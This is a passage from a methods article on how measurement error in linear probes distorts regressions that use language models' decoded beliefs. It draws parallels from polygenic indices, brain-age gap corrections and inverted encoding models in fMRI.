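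A simple companion test is to fit the same ridge pipeline directly to the answers in the prompt, without a language model. This probe would learn how the questionnaires relate to each other from the students' real answers, which serve as labels. If its slopes were also around 1.4 to 1.8, the slopes from the activations would be no evidence that the model had worked out those relationships itself. That would also explain why the probe slopes vary so little between models, since every model reads the same prompts. Hsu and colleagues' shuffling test doesn't rule this out. Assigning activations to the wrong students lowered the slope in Llama 3 8B Instruct from 1.70 to 0.25, but it also broke the link between each student's answers in the prompt and the labels.

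## Using a decoded belief to explain a model's choices

Regressing a model's choices on its decoded beliefs can test whether the beliefs explain the choices, but errors in the probe can weaken, inflate or hide the relationship. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) reports a regression of this kind that found no effect of belief, although the paper's other experiments show that at least one of the models acts on its beliefs.

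### The flight-recommendation study

In the task, a model recommends flights to a simulated user over five rounds. Each round offers three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. The model is shown the user's pick after each recommendation, so it can infer the weights over time.

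An ideal assistant, which is an ordinary computer program, does this with Bayes' rule:

posterior probability of the weights ∝ likelihood of the user's pick under those weights × prior probability of the weights

The assistant then calculates each flight's expected utility, which is the flight's weighted sum averaged over the current belief. Its choice policy gives each flight a probability proportional to the exponential of β times that expected utility, so a larger β puts more probability on the flight with the highest expected utility.

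Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. The Bayes-tuned model learned to imitate the assistant's recommendations, and the oracle-tuned model learned to predict the user's actual picks. The Bayes-tuned model agreed with the assistant 84% of the time and the oracle-tuned model 69%, compared with 33% for guessing.

They then fitted linear probes to the assistant's beliefs. For each feature, a probe outputs a probability for each of the five possible weights. Its error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its probabilities from the assistant's, which is zero when the two agree. The table gives the best layer for each quantity.

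| Decoded quantity | Measure | Bayes-tuned | Oracle-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (belief after round 4) | KL divergence | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Posterior (belief after round 5) | KL divergence | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood (approximated by the change in belief) | correlation | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Choice policy | agreement with the assistant's top choice | 0.87 | 0.71 |

A prior that gives all five weights equal probability would have a divergence of about 0.66. For the Bayes-tuned model, the probes' divergence was roughly 60% lower than this, and for the oracle-tuned model it was roughly 40% lower.

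The regression tested whether a model's actual policy diverges more from the assistant's when its decoded prior does, and it showed almost no relationship. For the oracle-tuned model, a one-standard-deviation increase in the prior's divergence was associated with a 0.0025 change in the policy's divergence (95% confidence interval −0.025 to 0.030). The slope for the Bayes-tuned model was 0.013. When the decoded policy's divergence was the predictor instead, the slope was 0.19 and R² rose from 0.02 to 0.46. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that the null result does not show that beliefs don't matter.

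### Three slopes from the same activations

To see what probe error does to such a regression, suppose the model in the car-ownership example recommends a number of parking spaces per 100 households. The number rises by 0.5 for each percentage point in the model's belief. As before, the belief has a variance of 64 and the activation x adds noise with a variance of 16. If the choice is related to the reading only through the belief, then

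observed slope = true slope × calibration slope of the belief on the reading

| Reading | Multiple of x's distance from 50 | Calibration slope | Observed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshrunk activation (classical error) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Unpenalized probe (Berkson error) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Ridge probe, λ/n = 20 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

When the reading contains classical noise, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability, 0.8. The best linear prediction gives the right slope, while the ridge output, which the penalty has compressed further, gives a slope that is a quarter too large. All three readings predict the choices equally well, so R² cannot be used to identify the right slope.

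Standardizing the readings, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did, removes these differences in scale but not the noise. A one-standard-deviation increase in the belief adds 4 parking spaces, but a one-standard-deviation increase in any of the three readings is associated with only 3.58 more spaces, which is 4 times the square root of the reliability. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) derives this square-root rule for traits that researchers infer from survey answers and then standardize.

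Control variables make the noise more harmful, because they explain part of the belief but none of the noise. Suppose the prompt states each town's average income, which accounts for 48 of the belief's variance of 64. The remaining variance of 16 is only as large as the noise variance, so the slope on the unshrunk activation falls to 0.25 and the slope on the unpenalized output falls to 0.31. The rest of the effect appears in the coefficient on income. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model mostly reacts to the stated income directly and makes little use of its belief about cars.

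### Whether probe error can explain the null result

In the published intervals, the upper limit of the slope on belief divergence is about 0.03 for both models. If the true slope were as large as the 0.19 for the decoded policy, noise would have to shrink it to about a sixth of its size. By the square-root rule, the predictor's reliability would be only about 0.03. Reliability could be that low even though the probe removes 60% of the mismatch, because the predictor in this regression is the belief's distance from the ideal, which is much harder to measure than the belief itself.

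Suppose the car-ownership model's belief differs from an ideal observer's by an amount that averages zero and has a variance of 2. The activation adds noise with a variance of 16, so the measured differences have a variance of 18 and a reliability of 1/9. If everything is Gaussian, squaring the differences lowers the correlation between true and measured values from 1/3 to 1/9, so a standardized slope of 0.19 would appear as 0.02. KL divergence behaves much like a squared difference when two distributions are close, so ordinary probe error could produce the null result even if the beliefs themselves were decoded with a reliability of 0.8.

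Noise also makes the model look further from the ideal than it is. In this example, it raises the average squared difference from 2 to 18 and the average absolute difference from 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points. Part of the oracle-tuned model's larger divergence of 0.40 could therefore come from a noisier reading. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that their divergences may partly reflect the limits of linear decoding.

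Scale errors can also inflate a divergence. In two further test sets, the simulated user picked at random in one or three rounds. The beliefs decoded from the Bayes-tuned model were far too confident, with divergences of 0.52 and 0.58. Raising every decoded probability to the power 0.2 and renormalizing, which turns odds of 32 to 1 into 2 to 1, cut these to 0.083 and 0.059. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that the error comes from the probes, which they had trained only on conversations without random picks. But the model itself might also be overconfident after random picks, and rescaling its decoded beliefs toward the assistant's would hide that.

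They also put the decoded priors into the assistant's formula for expected utility. The resulting recommendations matched the assistant's 86% of the time for the Bayes-tuned model, slightly more often than that model's own recommendations did, and 78% of the time for the oracle-tuned model, a clear improvement on its own. The decoded beliefs are therefore far from pure noise. But because the probes learned from the assistant's beliefs, this agreement is only weak evidence that they can detect a model's small departures from those beliefs, as the regression requires.

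Even a perfectly measured departure may not affect the choice. If all three flights cost the same, a mistaken belief about the price weight is harmless, but it still adds to the divergence. A fairer test would be to calculate the policy that each decoded belief implies for the flights on offer, then regress the model's actual choice probabilities on that policy.

The interventions are better evidence than the regression. Tsvilodub and colleagues moved the activations halfway toward the average for conversations with an extreme belief about one feature, across 8 layers and 33 tokens. They scored how often the model's recommendation changed when the assistant's would and stayed the same when the assistant's wouldn't, weighting both kinds of case equally. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5. The Bayes-tuned model scored 0.77, so its beliefs do affect its choices. The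 oracle-tuned model scored 0.52, but the layers and tokens had been chosen to suit the Bayes-tuned model.

### Regression calibration

The observed slope is off by the calibration slope, so a researcher can correct for this by replacing each reading with the average belief among cases with that reading, then running the regression. In *Scalar-on-function regression with measurement error in the functional regressors*, Cai, Xie and Ogden (2026) count this method, called regression calibration, among the default approaches to measurement error.

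Regression calibration requires, for some of the cases, a better measurement of the belief than the probe's output. The researcher regresses that measurement on the probe's output and all the control variables, uses the fitted model to predict the belief in every case, and then regresses the choices on the predictions. For the ridge output in the example, the fitted slope is 1.25, which lowers the slope for parking spaces from 0.625 to 0.50. Repeating both regressions on resampled data gives standard errors that include the uncertainty in the calibration.

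The better measurement doesn't have to be exact. In *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, Shaw and Shepherd (2026) distinguish a validation subset, which contains true values, from a calibration subset, whose measurements contain only random error. In nutrition research, biomarkers can calibrate what people say they eat. The nearest equivalent for a language model is its answers to neutral questions, if their errors average zero at every level of belief and are unrelated to the probe's errors. The truth itself can serve as the better measurement only if the model is calibrated. In the overconfident version of the example, where the activation is the belief, calibrating against the truth would shrink a perfect reading by a factor of 0.8 and inflate the slope to 0.625.

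The method is also only approximate when the relationship is curved, as it usually is for a choice between options. *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration* tests it on simulated cancer risks that have a curved relationship with radiation dose. The bias at a dose of 1 gray was about 60% when the Berkson errors shared between people and the unshared ones were both large, and below 30% otherwise.

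Errors can affect the choice as well as the belief. Shaw and Shepherd give the example of a wrong diagnosis date in a medical record, which causes errors in both the patient's recorded initial health and the recorded time until the outcome. A pessimistic wording might likewise lower both the decoded car ownership and the recommended number of parking spaces without changing the model's belief. Calibrating the decoded belief alone would not remove the resulting correlation. One method Shaw and Shepherd suggest for such errors is multiple imputation, which uses the validated cases to estimate how the true values of both variables relate to the recorded ones, fills in several plausible versions of the remaining cases, and combines the results. A researcher could use it here only if the model's belief were known in some cases.

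### Adding noise and extrapolating back

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which Cook and Stefanski proposed in 1994, needs no better measurement of the belief, but it does need the variance of the noise. The researcher deliberately adds more noise to the readings, records how the slope falls, and extrapolates back to no noise at all. If θ is the added variance as a multiple of the original noise variance, the total noise is proportional to 1 + θ, so θ = −1 corresponds to a perfect reading. For the unshrunk activation, the slopes are as follows:

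| θ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.333 | 0.308 | 0.286 |

Extrapolating to θ = −1 with a straight line gives 0.45, and a quadratic curve gives 0.49. A curve of the form a + b/(θ + c) gives exactly 0.50, but Cai and colleagues note that fitting it can be numerically unstable, so the quadratic is still attractive. If the readings contained as much noise as signal, the quadratic would do much worse, raising the slope from 0.25 to only 0.37.

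Cai and colleagues consider it a major limitation that SIMEX requires knowing the noise variance. If the researcher in the example assumed a variance of 8 instead of 16, even the right curve would give a slope of only 0.44. SIMEX also corrects for noise but not for scale. It would raise the unpenalized probe's slope, which is already right at 0.50, to 0.625.

*Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (Deng and Li, 2026) applied SIMEX to scores that resemble a probe's output. Deng and Li averaged the word vectors of each user's weekly posts on Keep, a Chinese fitness app, and projected the average onto a line between two sets of words. For commitment to a goal, one set included "persistence" and the other "hesitation". They used the scores to predict the following week's exercise in about 2.6 million weekly records. SIMEX, with 30 simulations at each of the five noise levels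 above and a quadratic curve, raised the coefficient for goal commitment from 0.0689 to 0.0792. The uncorrected coefficients for all eight scores were 11% to 15% smaller than the corrected ones.

Deng and Li do not state the noise variance they used, although it determines the size of the correction. Their correction for goal commitment implies that noise makes up about 13% of the score's variance after adjusting for the controls, but another of their results suggests the share could be higher. The uncorrected coefficient was 0.103 in weeks with at least 20 usable words and 0.042 in weeks with fewer. If noise alone caused this difference, the true coefficient would be at least 0.103, though weeks in which people write more may also differ in other ways.

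### Probes as instruments for each other

Instrumental variables can correct for noise of unknown size, given two readings of the same belief with independent noise. The slope is then

covariance of the choice with reading 2 / covariance of reading 1 with reading 2

In the example, this ratio is 32/64 = 0.50, because independent noise adds nothing to either covariance. A researcher can get two readings by training one probe on each half of the training sample, so that accidental correlations in one half don't recur in the other.

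Like SIMEX, the method leaves the scale uncorrected. Two ridge outputs with the multiple of 0.64 and independent noise would give a slope of 0.50/0.64 = 0.78, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.625. Similarly, standardized readings in the example give 4.47 parking spaces per standard deviation instead of 4. Jerzak and Jessee instead divide the ordinary slope for one half by the square root of the correlation between the two halves, which gives 3.58/√0.8 = 4. This assumes that the errors in the two halves are equally large and independent of each other, of the belief and of everything else that affects the choice.

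Jerzak and Jessee illustrate the difference with 3,059 respondents to a 2024 US election survey. They measured political knowledge with four factual questions and used it to predict how strongly people regarded voting as a duty. The ordinary slope was 0.419, plain instrumental variables gave 1.143, and the corrected method gave 0.620. A full statistical model of knowledge and duty together gave 0.668. Another popular method, which draws random plausible scores for each person, runs the regression on each set and averages the slopes, gave 0.200. Its slope was lower because the draws add noise and are made without using the outcome, which carries information about knowledge. Drawing plausible beliefs around a probe's outputs would shrink a slope in the same way.

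### Evidence from polygenic indices

Geneticists have tested these corrections on predictors that work much like linear probes. A polygenic index is a weighted sum of a person's genetic variants that predicts a trait such as height. Its weights, like a probe's, contain sampling error because they are estimated by regression, in this case on a large discovery sample.

van Kippersluis, Biroli and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming attenuation bias in regressions using polygenic indices*, compared two corrections. One builds indices from two separate discovery samples, divides them by the square root of their correlation to correct the scale, and uses each as an instrument for the other. The other rescales the coefficient to match a separate estimate of how much of the trait the measured variants explain together, known as SNP heritability. In their simulations the true coefficient was 0.5.

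| Discovery sample | People analysed | Uncorrected | Instruments | Heritability rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 0.209 | 0.522 | 0.414 |
| Small | 16,000 | 0.204 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Large | 1,000 | 0.392 | 0.505 | 0.472 |
| Large | 16,000 | 0.387 | 0.499 | 0.500 |

Analysing more people does nothing for the uncorrected coefficient, which improves only with a larger discovery sample. The instruments were nearly unbiased, but with a small discovery sample and 1,000 people, their 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 1.03. van Kippersluis and colleagues put the bias at roughly 1/F, where

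F = r²(N − 2) / (1 − r²)

and r is the correlation between the two indices in N people. If r is 0.1 and N is 1,000, F is about 10 and the bias about 10%.

The corrections were then applied to 35,282 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The first set of instruments came from two different studies, and the second came from random halves of one study.

| Trait | Uncorrected | Instruments, two studies | Instruments, random halves | Heritability rescaling |
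|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.394 |
| Education, within families | 0.142 | 0.184 | 0.170 | – |
| Height | 0.583 | 0.652 | 0.625 | 0.728 |
| Height, within families | 0.537 | 0.614 | 0.571 | – |

Instruments from two studies raised the coefficient by 22% for education and 12% for height, but the true values are unknown here. Heritability rescaling gives higher figures, but in the simulations it overshoots when people tend to choose partners similar to themselves. It also has no obvious counterpart for probes, since nobody has a separate estimate of how much of a model's choices its belief explains. A larger coefficient doesn't always change the conclusions. In *Prenatal Sugar Consumption and Late-Life Human Capital and Health* (2023), such instruments typically raised both the coefficient of interest and its standard error, and the findings stayed much the same.

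Comparing siblings exposes an error that instruments do not correct. Siblings have the same parents, so the comparison removes most of the influence of family background, and the corrected coefficient for education falls from 0.337 to 0.184. *The Economics and Econometrics of Gene–Environment Interplay* explains that an index also picks up environments shaped by the parents' genes, such as a home that favours education. *An Updated Polygenic Index Repository* describes two sources of error in the weights, which are estimated from a finite sample and reflect associations instead of causal effects. Using separate discovery samples makes only the sampling errors independent.

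### Errors that two probes share

Two probes trained on separate halves of the data still share every error in the activations, such as the effects of a town's fame or the prompt's wording. All the noise in the car-ownership example is in the activations, so instrumental variables would leave the slope unchanged.

Suppose instead that the noise variance of 16 consists of 12 from noise in the activations and 4 from errors in the weights. The covariance between the two readings is then 64 + 12 = 76, so the slope is 32/76 = 0.42, barely better than the uncorrected 0.40. More training data would reduce only the variance from weight errors.

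The probes also learn from the same kind of labels, so in the flight study, any two probes trained on the assistant's beliefs would tend to hide the same systematic departures from those beliefs, such as overconfidence. Both would miss any part of the belief that the model stores nonlinearly, and the same penalty would turn both toward the same high-variance directions. Careless splitting adds another shared error. *Human brain anatomy reflects separable genetic and environmental components of socioeconomic status* builds two polygenic indices from random halves of a sample without putting close relatives in opposite halves. For a probe, that would mean putting every wording of a statement about the same town in the same half.

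A researcher can remove some of the shared noise by applying one probe to activations from one wording of the question and the other probe to activations from a paraphrase. If the extra 12 in the covariance came entirely from wording and the belief stayed the same, the covariance would fall to 64 and the slope would return to 0.50. If the 12 came from fame, which affects both wordings, the covariance and slope would not change.

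The choice should come from a third prompt, because otherwise noise in the activations behind one of the readings might also influence the choice. But if the model's belief really varies from prompt to prompt, the correction would then discard some of the influence that the researcher set out to measure, because a fluctuation that affects the model's choice is part of the estimate the model uses.

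## Age and visual features decoded from brain scans

Neuroscientists have long corrected shrunken predictions in studies of brain age, the age that a regression predicts from a person's brain scan. The brain age gap is this prediction minus the person's true age. Researchers usually read a positive gap as a sign that the brain has aged faster than normal, and they have linked it to smoking, diabetes and high blood pressure. The true ages are already known, so these researchers care only about how the predictions differ from them, just as a researcher looking for errors in a model's beliefs cares about how those beliefs differ from the truth.

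### Why the gap depends on true age

These regressions make young people look too old and old people too young. Even the best linear predictor does this, because its response slope equals R². The gap is the prediction minus the true age, so the slope of the gap on true age is R² − 1, which is negative unless the prediction is perfect. Dividing by the spread of the gap gives

correlation of the gap with true age = −√(1 − R²)

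Butler, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Pitfalls in Brain Age Analyses*, trained a regression on the scans of 317 people aged 8 to 22 and applied it to 862 others with a history of mental illness. Predicted and true age correlated at 0.773. For that value, the formula gives a correlation of −0.63 between true age and the gap (predicted minus true age), and the observed correlation was −0.60.

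Smith, Vidaurre and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of brain age delta from brain imaging*, describe the extreme case, in which the scans contain no information about age. The regression then predicts the average age for everyone, so the gap between predicted and true age is the average minus the person's true age. Any trait that changes with age will correlate with this gap, even though the gap has nothing to do with the brain. Smith and colleagues write that regularization, noise in the scans, and limits on the ages a study recruits pull real predictions toward the average age.

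### Two corrections

Suppose the people in a study have a mean age of 60 and the best linear predictor of age has an R² of 0.5. The average prediction at each age is then 30 + 0.5 × age, which is 65 for 70-year-olds. If one 70-year-old gets a prediction of 68, the uncorrected gap (predicted age minus actual age) is −2 years, even though the prediction is 3 years above the average for that age.

The first correction, which Smith and colleagues recommend, regresses the gap on true age and keeps the residual. The average gap at 70 is −5, so this person's corrected gap is −2 − (−5) = +3. Many researchers then add the corrected gap to the true age and call the result, 73, the corrected predicted age.

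The second correction, the linear calibration used on the wealth maps, inverts the fitted line. The corrected prediction is (68 − 30)/0.5 = 76, so the gap is +6. Ann-Marie de Lange and James Cole compared the two corrections in a 2020 commentary, and *Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms* (2026) uses the second.

| | Prediction | Gap | Correlation with true age, all people | Typical error, all people |
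|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68 | −2 | 0.71 | 5.7 years |
| Gap regressed on true age | 73 | +3 | 0.89 | 4.0 years |
| Prediction rescaled | 76 | +6 | 0.71 | 8.0 years |

The typical error is the root mean square. The second corrected gap is twice the first for every person, because rescaling divides the same deviation by the slope of 0.5. Both gaps therefore have the same correlation with blood pressure or any other trait, and a significance test between patients and healthy people gives the same result with either, but the difference in years between the groups is twice as large with the second. *Mind the gap* (de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues, 2022) points out that this makes it hard to compare differences in years between studies that used different corrections.

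### Accuracy that comes from the true age

The two corrections have opposite effects on apparent accuracy. Rescaling leaves the correlation at 0.71 and raises the typical error to 8 years, which is no better than guessing 60 for everyone. The first correction seems to improve both figures, but it does so by using the answer. Written out, its corrected prediction is

prediction − 30 + 0.5 × true age

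so half of each person's true age goes straight into the estimate. The less the scans reveal about age, the larger this share becomes.

Butler and colleagues derive the result for linear regression. If r is the original correlation between predicted and true age, the corrected one is

1 / √(1 + r²(1 − r²))

A useless model, with r = 0, gets a perfect correlation of 1. The formula never falls below 0.894, its value when r² is 0.5. (Butler and colleagues give the minimum as 0.918, but that is the value at r = 0.5.)

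They also list published examples, including one paper in which the squared correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.88 and another in which it rose from 0.66 to 0.84, so the model that was weaker at first ended up looking better. In the paper by Smith and colleagues, one model's correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.99. The table also includes the youths whom Butler and colleagues studied and two samples that de Lange and colleagues analysed.

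| Data | Correlation before | Correlation after | Mean absolute error before | Mean absolute error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 862 people aged 8–22 | 0.773 | 0.884 | – | – |
| UK Biobank, 37,156 people aged 45–82 | 0.728 | 0.898 | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |
| Cam-CAN, 622 people aged 18–87 | 0.870 | 0.927 | 7.4 years | 6.0 years |

Fitting the correction on separate people does not stop it from inflating the correlation between predicted and true age. When de Lange and colleagues estimated the slope and intercept in one half of the UK Biobank sample and applied them to the other, the correlation still rose from 0.722 to 0.898, because the formula uses the true age of every test person. They also shuffled up to 75% of the ages before training, which destroyed most of the relationship between scans and age. In the UK Biobank, the models with the most shuffling improved the most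 after correction.

Low errors can be just as misleading. In *The brain age gap as a predictor of alcohol initiation in adolescence* (2026), the uncorrected predictions correlated with true age at only 0.24, yet correction lowered the mean absolute error from 2.28 to 1.43 years. Smith and colleagues found that the smallest corrected gaps came from a model that had completely failed to predict age. When a model gives everyone nearly the same prediction, nobody deviates much from the average prediction for their age.

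### What corrected gaps are still good for

The corrected gap is still a sensible basis for comparing groups, because it measures how far a person's prediction lies from the average prediction for people of the same age. Suppose a study's patients have an average age of 70, its healthy volunteers have an average age of 60, and the disease has no effect on the brain. In the example above, the uncorrected gaps average −5 for the patients and 0 for the volunteers, so the patients' brains seem five years younger than their actual age. The corrected gaps average 0 in both groups.

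Le, Kuplicki and colleagues (2018), in *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE*, therefore recommend either using an age-adjusted gap or, in linear regressions, controlling for true age. Butler and colleagues accept that controlling for true age removes the linear effect of age from a group difference. In their data, scores on complex reasoning tasks correlated with age at 0.54, with the uncorrected gap at −0.30, and with the corrected gap at −0.01. The uncorrected gap's correlation with age was −0.60, so if age were the only link between the scores and that gap, they would correlate at about −0.60 × 0.54 = −0.32.

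Removing age can also reveal associations. Smith and colleagues applied their method to about 19,000 people in the UK Biobank and compared the gaps with 5,792 other measurements, such as blood pressure and cognitive scores, after adjusting those for age too. The corrected gap had consistently stronger associations with these measurements than the uncorrected one. In their simulations, where they knew the difference between each person's brain age and true age, the corrected gap also estimated that difference more accurately.

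De Lange and colleagues likewise consider the gap useful for comparing patients with healthy people, but advise researchers to inspect the uncorrected predictions first. If these barely vary, the corrected gaps contain little information about the brain. Researchers may also be misinterpreting even well-measured gaps. Smith, Miller and Nichols (2025) conclude in *Characterising ongoing brain aging and baseline effects from cross-sectional data* that a single gap per person probably reflects long-standing differences between people more than how fast their brains are ageing now.

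The algebra is settled, but practice still varies. *Current challenges and future directions for brain age prediction*, a 2025 review of work on children and adolescents, warns that some corrections inflate R². Among studies from 2026, *Deviation in development of dorsal association tracts during preadolescence* reports accuracy only for uncorrected predictions, while *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* reports an R² of 0.76 before correction and 0.81 after. *Mapping the brain-web morphology to characterise ageing and cognitive impairment* tried several corrections, including rescaling, and adopted the one that regresses the gap on true age because it had the lowest error. The comparison was unfair because rescaling, unlike the adopted method, does not use the test person's age.

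### The same mistake with a probe

A researcher can easily do this to a linear probe. In the car-ownership example, the ridge output averages 50 + 0.41 × (true figure − 50) for towns with a given true figure. If the researcher regresses the probe's errors on the true figures and adds the residuals to the true figures, the correlation with the truth rises from 0.72 to 0.93 and the mean squared error falls from 50.8 to 16.0.

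However, the corrected output measures the model's belief less accurately, and its mean squared error against that belief rises from 14.8 to 22.5. For towns with a true figure of 70, the model's belief is 62.8, but the corrected outputs average 70 because the correction makes up for knowledge the model lacks.

Researchers should choose the layer and λ, and report the probe's accuracy, before applying any correction that uses the test item's label, even if they fitted the correction on other items. After such a correction, a probe that picks up no information looks perfect. The label is still useful as a control variable. To test whether a model's estimates of car ownership are higher for famous towns than for obscure ones with the same true figure, a researcher can regress the probe's outputs on both fame and the true figure. If there is a difference, the researcher would still need to run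 the usual checks that it comes from the model's beliefs and not from the probe.

### A broader response from a weaker signal

The second dispute is about the shape of a decoded response. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that each contain a great many neurons. In the primary visual cortex, many neurons respond most strongly to lines at one preferred angle, and less strongly as the angle moves away from it. The tuning width describes how gradually the response falls. Recordings from single neurons in animals show that lowering an image's contrast weakens the response but doesn't change the tuning width.

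Liu, Cable and Gardner (2017), in *Inverted encoding models of human population response conflate noise and neural tuning*, tested whether a popular decoding method would show the same thing in people. An inverted encoding model assumes a small number of channels, each with a bell-shaped response centred on a different angle. A first regression estimates how much each channel contributes to each voxel:

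voxel responses = W × channel responses

The researcher then uses the fitted weights W to work backwards from new scans:

estimated channel responses = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ × voxel responses

Centring these estimates on the true angle and averaging them over trials gives a curve that peaks at that angle and looks much like a neuron's tuning curve.

Six volunteers viewed striped patterns at eight angles, with a contrast of either 20% or 80%. Liu and colleagues fitted a separate model for each contrast. The decoded curve had a half-width of 25.6 degrees at high contrast and 42.0 degrees at low contrast. Taken literally, this would mean that human neurons become less selective when contrast is low, unlike neurons in animals.

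Liu and colleagues then simulated 100 voxels, each containing a random mixture of neurons with a fixed tuning width. They set the noise to match the high-contrast curve. To imitate low contrast, they reduced the neurons' responses by 42.2%, the drop they had measured in the scans, and changed nothing else. The decoded curve broadened about as much as the real one had, so a weaker signal was enough to explain the result.

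The mechanism is probably the shrinkage that a ridge penalty causes, though Liu and colleagues do not describe it this way. A narrow peak consists of a broad wave plus finer waves that sharpen it. Noise in the estimated weights acts like λ/n and shrinks the finer waves more. With the numbers from the ridge example (noise of 20, and variances of 80 for the broad wave and 5 for the fine one), the broad wave keeps 80% of its size and the fine wave 20%. Reducing the signal by 42.2% cuts both variances to a third, and the waves then keep 57% and 8%. The fine wave loses proportionally more, so the peak becomes lower and broader.

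Comparing conditions in which the model fits equally well does not solve the problem. In the simulations, broader tuning also worsened the fit, because the voxels' responses then varied less with angle. As the noise approached zero, the decoded curve took the shape of the assumed channels, however the neurons were tuned.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018), in *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, agree that the decoded curve cannot reveal the tuning of single neurons. They argue that the method is meant to measure how well a whole population of neurons represents a stimulus. On that view, a broader curve at low contrast is a real finding about the population.

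They also object to the separate models, because the difference between the curves could come from the training scans, the test scans or both. They recommend training one model on equal numbers of trials from each condition, or on a separate task, and applying it to all the conditions. They acknowledge that the curve might still broaden at low contrast.

Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, argue that the decoded curve does not describe the population. They replaced the bell-shaped channels with two-humped ones, each a linear combination of the originals. The new model explained exactly as much of the variation between scans as the original and made identical predictions for new stimuli. But when noise was low, its decoded curve had two humps, even though every simulated neuron's tuning curve had one. The data therefore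 cannot determine which shape is correct, much as a network's behaviour cannot determine the scale of its activations.

Gardner and Liu recommend calculating the probability of each possible angle given the scan. The resulting curve has a single peak even with two-humped channels, and its width shows how precisely someone with the scan could tell which angle the person saw. Scanner noise also widens the curve, so its width does not show how sure the person was. Similarly, a calibrated probe's probabilities describe what someone reading the activations can know, not how sure the model is.

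Researchers still use the method, with various precautions. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* (2023) simulates brain signals from several rival neural codes, decodes them all the same way and compares the results with real recordings. This avoids interpreting the decoded curve literally, but it can only choose among the codes it simulates. *Decoding time-resolved neural representations of orientation ensemble perception* (2024) responds to Gardner and Liu by showing that the effect disappears when the labels are shuffled. This shows that the recordings contain information about the stimulus, but not that the decoded shape is independent of the assumed channels. A second analysis in the same study, based on probabilities instead of channels, found no significant effect. *Multimodal evidence challenges the effectiveness of probabilistic cueing for establishing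 sensory expectations* (2025) still interprets higher decoding accuracy as a more precise neural representation. Both sides now accept that a decoded width reveals little about single neurons, but they have not agreed on what it does measure.

### A flatter reading or a less certain model

Probe outputs can cause the same confusion. Suppose a researcher decodes a model's beliefs about car ownership in different towns after a short prompt and again after a long one, and the model's belief about some of these towns is 70 both times. After the long prompt, the activation varies 42.2% less with the belief, while the noise stays the same. An unpenalized probe trained on the short prompt gives these towns an average of 66 after the short prompt and 59 after the long one. The model seems to have become less sure about the towns and moved its estimates toward the overall average of 50.

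Training a separate probe for the long prompt raises the second figure only to 61. The new probe adjusts to the weaker signal, but the reliability of the activation has fallen from 0.80 to 0.57, so the best linear prediction shrinks more toward the mean. Using a single fixed probe, as Sprague and colleagues would recommend, ensures that the difference between the figures comes from the activations, but the activations may differ for reasons other than the belief.

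A researcher can check this by adapting the simulation by Liu and colleagues. The researcher adds noise to the short-prompt activations until replicates agree only as well as they do after the long prompt, which in the example takes noise with a variance of 32. A probe refitted to the noisier activations then gives the towns an average of 61, the same as the separate probe for the long prompt, although the belief has not changed. The flatter reading is therefore no evidence that the model has become less certain.

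The lower reliability isn't evidence against the model having lost information about the towns, because its beliefs would then vary less, which would also lower the reliability. The model's behaviour can help separate the two explanations. If it recommends parking spaces in proportion to its belief, a less certain model should recommend numbers closer to the average after the long prompt. If only the signal that the probe reads has weakened, the recommendations should stay the same.
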